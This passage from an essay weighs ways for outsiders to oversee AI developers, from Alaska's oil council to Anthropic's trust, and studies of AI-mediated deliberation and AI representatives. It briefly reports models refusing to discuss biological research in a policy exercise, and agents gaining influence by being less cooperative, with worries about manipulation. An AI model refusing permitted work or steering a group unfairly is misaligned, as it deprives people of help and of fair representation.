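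National elections are a slow route to such laws, and the patients in Nairobi had no vote in the American elections of November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voters' backlash in those elections, though 80,000 Hours campaigns on the risks of AI and may overestimate their influence on voters. It reports that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a strict AI law, it would need 40 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

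## What gives outsiders a hold over a company?

A strict AI law would need dozens of Republican votes to override a veto, so it may be a long way off. Even without one, outsiders can influence a company if they have something its managers can't easily take away. That might be information about what the company does, a secure source of money, legal standing (the right to take a dispute to a court or regulator), or power over a particular decision. Most arrangements provide only one or two of these. A citizens' council in Alaska has had good information and secure money since 1990, and it has changed how oil companies operate there without a vote on anything they do.

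### The Prince William Sound council

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. It had loaded at Valdez, where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends. Several oil producers own Alyeska, the company that runs the pipeline and its terminal.

Some local people had seen the danger. Devens (2000), in *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil*, recalls that residents of Cordova, a fishing town, had repeatedly asked Alyeska to work with them and that it had always refused. Devens was mayor of Valdez at the time of the spill and later directed the council. His city had tried to pay for its own spill equipment with an extra property tax on Alyeska. The state fought the tax in court. The case was still going on when the spill happened, and the city eventually lost.

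Within two months of the spill, Alyeska had become receptive. The citizens negotiated with it through the autumn and signed a contract in February 1990. They secured access to Alyeska's facilities on the same terms as government officials, a guaranteed budget, and a promise that the council would exist for as long as oil flowed. According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the company has no right to "any degree of control over the formation or operation" of the council. (PWSRCAC is the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council itself.)

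Alyeska had a good reason to sign because Congress was about to require something similar. PWSRCAC's *Oil Pollution Act 1990* acknowledges that many of the people setting up the council were also lobbying for the law. Devens doubts there would have been a contract without the prospect of a law.

The law protects the council's funding. The U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* (2015) keeps official approval of the terminal's and the tankers' oil spill plans valid only while the companies fund the citizens' programme. Alyeska therefore can't stop paying without endangering its permission to operate. Federal agencies must also consult the council before taking substantive action on the terminal's permits, except in an emergency.

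The law is weak in other ways. The citizens' councils can only advise, and they can't sue except over contracts. When a body of industry and government representatives rejects a council's advice, it must give written reasons within five days. But the Prince William Sound council qualifies under an alternative route for existing organisations, so this duty may not bind Alyeska.

The council is a stakeholder forum, not a mini-public. In 2000 it had 18 member organisations, including towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing and tourism associations and environmentalists, and each appointed an unpaid director. It also had 17 staff positions and hired its own scientists. Devens thinks the directors need to know when to hire an expert but don't need to be experts themselves.

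PWSRCAC's budget was $2 million a year at first and is now over $4 million, but it has hardly grown in real terms because American consumer prices have also more than doubled since 1990. The council and Alyeska renegotiate the budget every three years, which gives the company some leverage. The council can do work outside the contract's scope, but it says it has to find other money for that.

### What the council changed, and where companies ignored it

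Some of the council's successes are easy to trace. In 1991 it decided that the sound had too few weather stations, spent two years seeking federal money and got $500,000, which paid for new equipment in 1995. It also questioned whether the available tugs could tow a disabled tanker. The council and the shipping companies paid for a joint study, which led to new escort procedures and tighter restrictions on tankers.

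A larger study of risks across the whole tanker system, finished in 1996, led to better escort vessels. Federal law already required tugs to escort many tankers in the sound, so the council can take credit only for improving the escorts.

George Busenberg, a policy researcher, has followed the council's work in several studies. In a 1999 article in *Policy Sciences*, he compared the 1996 risk study with an earlier dispute in which the two sides had relied on separate analysts. The rival analyses hadn't settled that dispute, but the joint team's findings were a basis for agreement. Each side could watch the research and make sure the other wasn't distorting it. The comparison covers only two cases, and relations had improved between them, so joint research may not be the only reason for the agreement. *Citizen Participation and Collaborative Environmental Management in the Marine Oil Trade*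 (Busenberg, 2007) again examines how citizens, industry and officials came to work together.

For the joint study, the oil companies shared confidential data on condition that the council's four representatives kept some of it from the public and even from the rest of the council. Devens reports that some people criticised this, but that the council thought it better to take part on those terms than not at all. A small group of cleared citizens overseeing an AI developer would face the same criticism, probably more often.

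The effect of the council's campaign over harmful vapours from the terminal is harder to judge. The council asked Alyeska to capture the vapours, and Alyeska refused unless the law required it or somebody showed that the terminal was harming people's health. Alyeska agreed nearly three years after the council took up the subject, but by then new federal rules were about to require the necessary equipment. The council may have brought the change forward by a few months, or not at all.

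The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993) that citizens had become much more involved but that they and the industry still mistrusted each other. They disagreed about which studies to do, when to release the results and how hard the council should push for change. In 1995 the council and Alyeska agreed on a procedure for handling disputes, including a rule against surprising each other. Devens credits the procedure with much better relations, though he adds that some citizens wanted the council to be more aggressive.

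The council seems to have stayed critical of Alyeska, even though getting on well with a company can make a watchdog less willing to criticise it. After vapour leaks at 12 of the terminal's 14 working oil tanks in 2022, the council used Alyeska's money to commission a report from a safety expert, Billie Garde. The report, *Assessment of Risks and Safety Culture at Alyeska’s Valdez Marine Terminal*, concluded in 2023 that there was an "unacceptable safety risk". PWSRCAC's *Two years later* reports that Alyeska then hired outside auditors, trained its supervisors and reviewed its overdue maintenance. However, employees were still bringing safety concerns to the council and Garde.

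The council also watches the regulators. In April 2023 it complained to Congress that government agencies no longer coordinated their oversight of the pipeline properly. GAO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025) found that the agencies had scaled back their joint work since the 1990s and that their roles were unclear in places, and recommended that they fix this.

The clearest case of a company not following the council's advice concerns an asphalt liner beneath the terminal's storage tanks. The liner is meant to keep leaked oil out of the ground, and each tank can hold about twice as much oil as the Exxon Valdez spilled. Alaska Public Media's *Dispute over Valdez oil terminal spill response plan continues* (2025) reports that inspectors have looked at only about 1% of the liner in 48 years, according to the City of Valdez, and that they found holes and leaks. The council and the city wanted Alyeska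 to inspect and repair the whole liner, or replace it. Alyeska puts the chance of a major spill from the tanks at about one in 100,000 years. Replacing the liner would be a huge job because it covers 50 acres under several feet of soil and gravel.

People tend to inspect where they expect trouble, so holes in the inspected 1% don't prove that the rest is just as bad. But Alyeska's estimate would be easier to trust if somebody had inspected the other 99%. In October 2025 the dispute was before an administrative judge.

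The City of Valdez, a member of the council, had asked for the hearing. The attachments to its *Request for Adjudicatory Hearing* include a letter from the council about the liner, and in another filing on the spill plan the city adopted the council's comments as its own. The council supplied research and the city supplied legal standing, a useful arrangement that a panel of unconnected individuals couldn't have managed.

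### The chemical industry's panels

The American chemical industry adopted a voluntary version of the same idea. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and four years later the industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Its members promised to improve safety, cut pollution and listen to the people living near their plants. Many set up community advisory panels, and there were more than 300 by the late 1990s.

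A typical panel has one or two dozen local residents, such as teachers, firefighters and business owners, who meet plant managers every month or two. The company usually pays for the meetings and has a large say in who joins. The panel has no guaranteed budget for its own scientists, and it sees what the managers choose to show it. The company can close the panel if it becomes a nuisance.

There is little direct evidence on what the panels achieved, and most of it is what participants and managers told researchers. Economists have studied Responsible Care as a whole more rigorously. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members didn't reduce pollution faster than other chemical companies and may have done so more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) compared more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, taking into account that companies chose whether to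 join. They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. However, another study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership made accidents less likely.

These results don't isolate the effect of the panels, since a plant could pollute more despite having a good panel. They do show that a company can promise to listen to its neighbours and still perform worse than companies that made no such promise. The results for pollution and accidents may differ because accidents are expensive for the company, whereas the neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. If so, voluntary programmes work best on problems the company already wants to solve.

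### Workers on the board

In several European countries, employees have votes on the company's board, which gives them more power than an advisory role would. German companies with more than 500 employees generally have to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Above 2,000 employees, workers get half the seats, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. United shareholders can therefore always win, except in the coal and steel industry, which has its own rules.

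In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in German law to measure the effects of giving workers seats on company boards. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring these seats in newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept the requirement for existing ones. Companies formed just before and just after the change were otherwise similar, so differences between them are probably due to the seats. Those with worker directors invested more and outsourced less. Their wages were no higher relative to what the same workers could earn elsewhere, and their profits did not clearly differ.

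Christine Blandhol and colleagues also found little effect on pay in Norway. Workers earned more at companies where they had board seats, but those companies were larger and more unionised, which accounted for the difference.

These findings suggest that AI companies could put outsiders on their boards without driving investors away. They give less reason to expect that a minority of seats would change what a company does. Worker directors seem to have helped workers and managers communicate, but they had very little effect even on workers' pay, which they had strong reason to try to raise.

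Employees also usually benefit when the company grows, especially if they own shares in it. AI oversight most needs outsiders without that interest, such as a hospital whose records an AI agent might open.

### Binding rulings on single posts

Unlike the Alaskan council, Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, but on a much narrower subject. Its members, mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, decide whether Meta was right to remove or keep individual posts on its platforms. Meta must obey unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which the company may refuse, though it has promised to respond publicly within 60 days.

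The Oversight Board's funding is fairly secure. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The board's access to information is less secure. In 2021 it complained that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment.

The board's most famous case shows both its independence and its limits. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021 and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't impose a penalty with no end date and no standards behind it. The ruling made Facebook adopt a clearer rule, but Facebook wrote that rule itself and set the suspension at two years.

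In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. These changes affected far more posts than all of the Oversight Board's rulings, and Meta announced them without consulting the board. The board could only criticise them afterwards, which it did. A similar board for an AI company could have the final word on whether a chatbot had wrongly refused a particular request, but be unable to stop the company from rewriting its policy on refusals.

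| | Information | Secure money | Legal standing | Power over a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaskan council | Same access to the terminal as officials | Yes, by contract and federal law | It can enforce its contract, and federal agencies must consult it | None |
| Chemical industry panel | What the plant offers | No | None | None |
| German worker directors | Board papers | They need little of their own | A statutory right to seats | A third or half of the votes, but shareholders can outvote them |
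| Meta's Oversight Board | Case material, mostly from Meta | Yes, through a trust | Limited to its founding documents | Binding on individual posts |

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI?

On paper, two AI companies have given outsiders much more power than any of these arrangements do. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. Early trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the heads of several charities.

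The trust has used this power to choose experienced business people, such as Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent and Reed Hastings of Netflix. The public had no part in choosing them, and it doesn't choose the trustees, who pick their own successors. There is no well-known case of the trust stopping Anthropic from doing something its managers wanted. That could mean the trust is ineffective, that managers avoid proposing things it would oppose, or that disagreements stay private. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

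Outsiders have almost no standing to enforce Anthropic's mission in court. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over that duty, and they normally need to own at least 2% of the shares together. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Campaigners could conceivably raise that much once a company's shares trade publicly, but judges give directors wide discretion in balancing the two.

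OpenAI's non-profit board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said that he hadn't been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

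The board had clear legal authority, but it had no way to keep the staff, who could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale depended on the company's survival. A better explanation of the decision might have won more of them over, but the episode shows that controlling an AI company's board does not guarantee control of the company.

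Public officials later had more success. OpenAI wanted to restructure in a way that would have ended its non-profit's control. Campaign groups pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, to act. After talks with the two officials, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. In the final arrangement, from October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A foundation committee can halt a model's release.

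Nobody outside has seen this committee block something the managers wanted. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation overruled the board, they would be overruling themselves. The attorneys general have been a more credible check, because OpenAI can't replace them and needed their approval. But their power came from charity law and OpenAI's request to restructure, and not every risky decision will involve such a request.

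### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

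Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones decide how the technology develops, and the world may be no safer. In terms of the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe, the old pledge committed Anthropic to going slowly even if every rival raced. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, so outsiders lost the pledge but gained some information.

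Even if the argument is right, Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals. Keeping the pledge had since come to look like a bigger sacrifice. The policy offered some protection, since the board had to approve changes and consult the trust, but this didn't preserve the pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change, and if they did, an outsider who had relied on the pledge had nobody else to appeal to.

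Companies sometimes resist pressure. One Project, a campaign group, notes in its manifesto *How to Make AI Serve the Public* that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to remove safety restrictions. Companies also still pause, as OpenAI did for 11 days in the autumn. But a promise that a company can cancel shows only what it intends today, so outsiders can't rely on it when a rival is ahead. Alyeska's promise to fund a council was different because, if it had broken the contract, a law would have required it to fund another council.

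### Citizens on the board

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that a worldwide assembly chosen by lottery replace OpenAI's appointed board members or join them. In *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, published by Democracy Without Borders, she and Rich Wilson describe the proposal and argue that companies can't fairly set the limits on AI because they profit from it. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to solve that problem, so Landemore and Wilson would keep the board but change who sits on it.

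The proposal is more practical than it may sound. The OpenAI Foundation already appoints the company's directors, so changing who controls the foundation would change who controls the company, without a new statute. But there are serious objections:

- Directors have legal duties, handle confidential information and approve budgets and executives' pay. An assembly that meets a few times a year can't do this work, and members who did it full-time would soon cease to be ordinary citizens.
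- Control of one company doesn't slow its rivals. If the assembly stopped a release, customers and staff could move to another developer.
- OpenAI's staff defeated a board of four in five days. An assembly of strangers would have even less of a relationship with them.
- Existing directors would have to agree to the change, and they would be giving up their own power.

Most of these objections are weaker if the assembly joins the board instead of replacing it and decides only a few specified matters. For example, the foundation's rules could require the assembly's consent before the company weakens a published risk threshold. Managers would still run the business, and the assembly could meet when somebody proposed a change. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade people with no shares in the company before dropping its pledge, though the rule wouldn't have settled whether dropping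 it was right.

The problem of rivals remains. An assembly might well have agreed that pausing alone was pointless.

### Public ownership

One Project wants the public to own governing shares in large AI companies. These could be an ordinary stake held by a public fund or a community trust, or a "golden share", which has little financial value but lets its holder veto certain decisions. Citizens' assemblies and similar bodies would direct how the owners vote, so that whoever won the last election didn't simply control the stake. One Project thinks the most likely opportunity to acquire such shares is a crisis in which an AI company needs a bailout.

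Ownership has an advantage over advice because shareholders can enforce their rights in court, but those rights depend on the terms of the deal. In 2025 the American government got more control from a single golden share in US Steel than from a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The golden share lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters. When the government agreed to take the Intel stake two months later, it promised to vote with the company's board on most matters.

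Both examples also gave power to the executive branch, which One Project wants to avoid. It proposes participatory bodies independent of any administration, but a legislature would have to create them and could later abolish them, as the Danish parliament abolished its technology board. One Project also overstates some of its evidence, describing the French climate convention's recommendations as binding although parliament weakened many of them.

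A deeper difficulty with public ownership is that owners want profits. One Project also wants to pay the public a dividend from AI, and notes that Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund is popular and durable. But people who receive a cheque from an industry have a reason to want it to grow. Norway's government owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor, and this hasn't made the country more willing to leave its oil in the ground. If AI paid for people's pensions, a pause in training would cost them money, and they might oppose it more strongly than private investors do.

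Buying a large stake is also expensive, since a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion at market price. Golden shares avoid most of that expense and are probably better if the aim is oversight rather than a share of the wealth.

### Could the Alaskan model work for AI?

The Alaskan council is cheaper than public ownership and doesn't require anyone to run a company. To copy it for frontier AI, a legislature would need to supply four things.

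The most important hold outsiders can have over a company is a permission it could lose. Alyeska funds the council because approval of its spill plan depends on that funding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but no official has to approve it, so developers have no approval to lose. A law could require developers to get their frameworks approved and make the approval lapse if they stopped funding a council.

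The council would also need members backed by organisations. Hospitals, schools, unions, patients' groups and the people who maintain widely used software could each appoint someone. The council would lose much of its value if the developers chose its members. To include people without an organisation, the law could require some seats to be filled by lottery.

A council overseeing AI would need broader access than the Alaskan wording grants. That wording lets the council see what government officials can see, which is valuable at an oil terminal because officials have a right to inspect it. American and British government testers see AI models mainly by agreement with the companies, so a council with equal access would also depend on the companies' agreement.

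An AI council would also need several times the budget of the Alaskan council, which has about $4 million a year. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, so $4 million would pay for ten such analyses a year and leave nothing for staff. Even the larger budget would be a trivial sum for the developers.

The analogy fails in some ways that better drafting wouldn't fix. The pipeline is 800 miles long and ends at Valdez, so its owners can't move it somewhere with weaker rules, whereas a developer can train a model in another state or country. The people at risk from a spill also know they are at risk, unlike a model's potential victims.

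An AI council would also have to work faster. Alyeska submits its spill plan every five years, and the council there could spend nearly three years on vapours while the terminal stayed essentially the same. An AI council that took that long would be advising on a model no longer in use.

The Alaskan law also came after a catastrophe that anyone could see on television, and even a successful model doesn't seem to spread without a new disaster. Congress intended the council as a trial for other American oil ports, but by 2000 no port outside Alaska had set one up. Lewis (2026), in *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens’ Advisory Council*, was still arguing for one on the Gulf Coast 36 years after the law passed.

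Finally, most of what the council asked for, such as escort tugs and weather stations, cost money and made shipping oil safer but didn't reduce how much oil the companies could ship. The council had no say in whether Alaska should export oil. A council overseeing AI could do a lot of good on decisions that similarly let a company keep its product, such as how it monitors its agents or when an agent must ask permission. It would have much less influence over whether to train a more dangerous model, because the safety measure would then be to give up the product.

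## Can AI tools widen participation without replacing people?

The Alaskan council spent nearly three years on one problem, and most citizens' assemblies have fewer than 200 members. AI tools might make participation faster and open it to far more people. They can summarise what people say and mediate between them, interview thousands of people at once, or take part in a discussion on somebody's behalf. How much people still do themselves varies widely between these uses. Someone whose opinion an AI mediator summarises still has to write, read and vote, while someone represented by an AI may not know that a discussion is taking place.

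### Mediating between people

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on British participants in 2023 and described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
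2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. Software counts these predictions like ballots in a ranked-choice election. The group sees the leading drafts and votes on them.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, the machine revises it, and the group votes again.

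This takes about 15 minutes per question. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to produce statements that people endorsed.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie, and professional mediators might have done better than the people who played the role. The AI's bigger advantage is speed, because it needed seconds and the human mediators needed minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave them somewhat more.

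*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) is too generous in describing the study's 5,734 participants as a representative sample. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine learned from a convenience sample with too few people over 65, though they got similar results when they repeated the test with a representative group.

The groups had at most five members. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge those statements ten at a time, and then merge the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over a single large summary.

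However, repeated merging can remove a minority's view. Suppose 20% of the residents hold a view, people are assigned to tables at random, and each statement keeps only what at least half of its sources support. The chance that five or more of the ten people at a table share the view is about 3%, so roughly three tables in 100 would pass it on. The next merge would keep it only if five tables in the same cluster had passed it on, so the view would disappear even though 200 people hold it. The Habermas Machine preserves minority views better than this rule does, but nobody has shown that it would still do so after three rounds of merging.

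Governments already use AI to summarise public comments. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used it on more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute, far more than a city's staff could normally analyse. He warns that summaries tend to understate disagreement. For example, if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, the software may put them in a general category such as "community impact". No international standard exists for such tools. Weinberg proposes that public bodies reject any tool that independent tests show to be worse than human summarisers at preserving dissent. This seems a sensible minimum, and organisers could test tools cheaply by planting a few unusual comments and checking whether they appear in the summary.

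*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a philosophical objection to the Habermas Machine from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for the most widely acceptable wording may settle a disagreement that people would have done better to explore. The objection matters less when a group has to produce an agreed text.

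### What Camden's online panel kept and lost

Participants in the Habermas Machine study never spoke to one another. That may have made them franker, but it gave them little chance to build trust or sympathy. A trial in the London borough of Camden shows more of what happens when people talk online.

Demos, a British think tank, ran the trial with the council and several technology companies between September 2025 and March 2026, with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The subject was adult social care, which supports people who need help because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases:

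- More than 1,200 residents typed what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. They spent 11 minutes on average.
- The organisers used a lottery to pick a balanced panel from nearly 800 of these people who were willing to do more. Forty-one took part in three online sessions with experts.
- More than 550 residents commented on the findings so far.
- Thirty panel members returned for 12 hours of discussion and agreed what they expected of the council, central government, care workers, communities and individuals. Each set of expectations won between 83% and 97% support.

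Much of the software disappointed the council. It didn't use one platform's predictions of where residents would agree, because the supplier hadn't resolved some technical questions. The organisers hoped an audio platform would let small groups run their own discussions, but the groups still needed human help and staff had to check the platform's AI analysis by hand. The panel also had to rush through 71 ideas in ten-minute rounds because of the platform, so the council has little confidence in the resulting ranking. Hardly anyone used a chatbot that answered questions from trusted documents. The panel held its final sessions entirely on Zoom.

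Human facilitators and faces seem to have been hard to replace. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one facilitator recalls that some groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Several participants would have preferred to see each other during the audio discussions. Even so, 83% to 93% of participants said they'd had opportunities to share their views in these sessions.

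Meeting online also had benefits. Some panel members said they could take part only because they didn't have to travel, and some thought people spoke more openly from their own homes. All 30 who finished felt they had been able to give their opinions. Those ratings leave out the 11 who didn't return, and Camden had no face-to-face panel for comparison.

The trial widened participation much more than deliberation. Fifty-nine per cent of the people in the first phase had never taken part in a council decision before, but only 41 residents discussed the subject with each other. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) attributes the large turnout to outreach through community groups and council channels, not to the technology. That outreach included leaflets, bus-shelter advertisements and a £1,000 prize draw. Men still made up only 29% of first-phase participants.

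The effect on policy is uncertain. In July 2026 officials asked the council's cabinet to note the findings, which will inform a strategy due for approval in 2027. Many of the residents' priorities matched what the council was already doing, so it will be hard to tell whether the residents' input changed anything. The council says it still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to fully online meetings.

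### Interviewing thousands of people

Unlike a survey form, an AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions, and it can talk to many people at once. Anthropic's interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users took a week, while one person doing eight interviews every working day would have needed about 40 years.

There is some evidence against interviewing people once and letting AI infer their views on later subjects. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent can write an opinion from the notes it keeps about its user, or interview the user about the subject first. The researchers compared the opinions within each discussion using a similarity score, on which 1 means that two texts are as alike as the method can detect. Opinions based on a fresh interview were more varied, with an average score of 0.649, compared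 with 0.745 for those written from notes.

In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and neither did outside agents that users connected to the site. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own assumptions were replacing what the agents knew about their users. Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views. Still, asking people again about each new subject is safer.

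### What gives an AI representative influence?

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest test of AI representatives so far. Jacy Reese Anthis of the University of Chicago led the work, with co-authors at Google DeepMind. The paper defines pluralistic agents as AI representatives that deliberate for individual people so that policy reflects diverse views.

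An initial test used simulated people, whom a language model played from invented life stories. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing these characters wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. The participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, though real people would probably have argued more. Of the 1,000 resulting sets of rules, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action.

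To force some disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities. On cybersecurity, for example, these were AI defences, liability for companies, certification, and better tools for the public. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, drafted the budget and revised it during the discussion. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its character wanted, scored as 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If a character wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 100 − 20 = 80.

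The researchers started 6,000 budget discussions and kept 5,947, because models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. They varied six things at random, and five affected how much influence an agent had. Agents had more influence when they spoke later or were instructed, as part of their character, to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to argue more analytically had no clear effect. Exaggerating a character's preferences worked less well than stating them accurately.

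A second run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how large these effects are.

| Change in the agent's instructions | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |

If the effects simply add up, the best instructions gain about nine points more than the worst. Having an agent in the discussion at all gained only 6.2 points, measured by how much more similar a character was to its own group's budget than to other groups' budgets. So how people instruct their agents could matter more than whether they have one. People who know how to prompt an AI would have an advantage, much as confident speakers do in a meeting. An organiser could reduce that advantage by limiting message length and rotating the speaking order, but the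 researchers haven't tested whether that works.

### Are people satisfied with an AI representative?

Anthis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 746 Americans, whom they recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing them to fit the results. Every participant tried three processes in random order, each on a randomly chosen AI policy topic:

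- In direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents, each playing an invented person.
- With a pluralistic agent, an AI interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using four invented interviews as well.

People liked direct discussion most and the single AI least. Pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap between the two in satisfaction and 82% in fairness. These percentages are the agents' lead over the single AI divided by direct discussion's lead over it. The first, second and fourth rows below use standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary, and the third uses average scores out of 10.

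| Measure | Calculation | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 / 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 / 0.30 | 82% before rounding |
| Rating of all three processes at the end | (6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1) | 53% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 / 0.20 | 40% |

The 68% means that satisfaction with the agent, on one questionnaire, was about two thirds of the way from satisfaction with the single AI to satisfaction with direct discussion. It doesn't mean that 68% of people were satisfied, or that an agent is 68% as good as taking part. On other satisfaction measures, the agent was nearer halfway. The whole gap between the single AI and direct discussion was also fairly small, at 0.38 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of direct discussion would be higher than one of the single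 AI about 61% of the time. The fairness result is stronger, because the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

A more serious limitation is that participants never deliberated with other people. Even in direct discussion, everyone else was an AI, and some participants struggled to keep up. The experiment therefore compares two ways of dealing with AI agents and can't show what people lose when an agent replaces them in a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an imagined discussion with other humans to being represented by an agent.

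Deliberation also matters for reasons other than satisfaction. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. That difference is small, but someone who sends an agent can't answer objections or reconsider during the discussion. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

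Anthis and colleagues present agents as a supplement to human participation and see promise in using them for discussions that rely on confidential information. An agent could, for instance, read a developer's unpublished test results on behalf of a panel member who isn't allowed to see them. The experiment didn't test this. The panel member couldn't check whether the agent had argued well, because its reasons would be confidential too, and the agent might run on a model made by the company under review. Using a few lay members with security clearance would be slower but easier to trust.

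### A world consultation on the companies' own chatbots

The most ambitious proposal for using AI to widen participation is Hélène Landemore's August 2026 plan for a global statement on AI, which has three tiers: chatbot consultation, online discussion and assemblies. She would prefer to start with face-to-face assemblies in as many countries as possible, but fears there may not be time.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Landemore would break the results down by region, because people in one region may care most about privacy and those in another about development. AI would also facilitate the online discussions in the second tier. The third-tier assemblies would take years.

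The companies' chatbots are the starting point because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, and no government can hold a conversation with so many people. If AI develops faster than expected, the world would at least have a draft. Landemore admits that the draft's legitimacy would be limited, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them.

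She also raises the problem of the models' own values. The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 100 countries since 1981, to 25 leading models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article, explains that the questions place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from economic security to personal freedom. According to Landemore, some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and the models as a group showed less moral diversity than people do.

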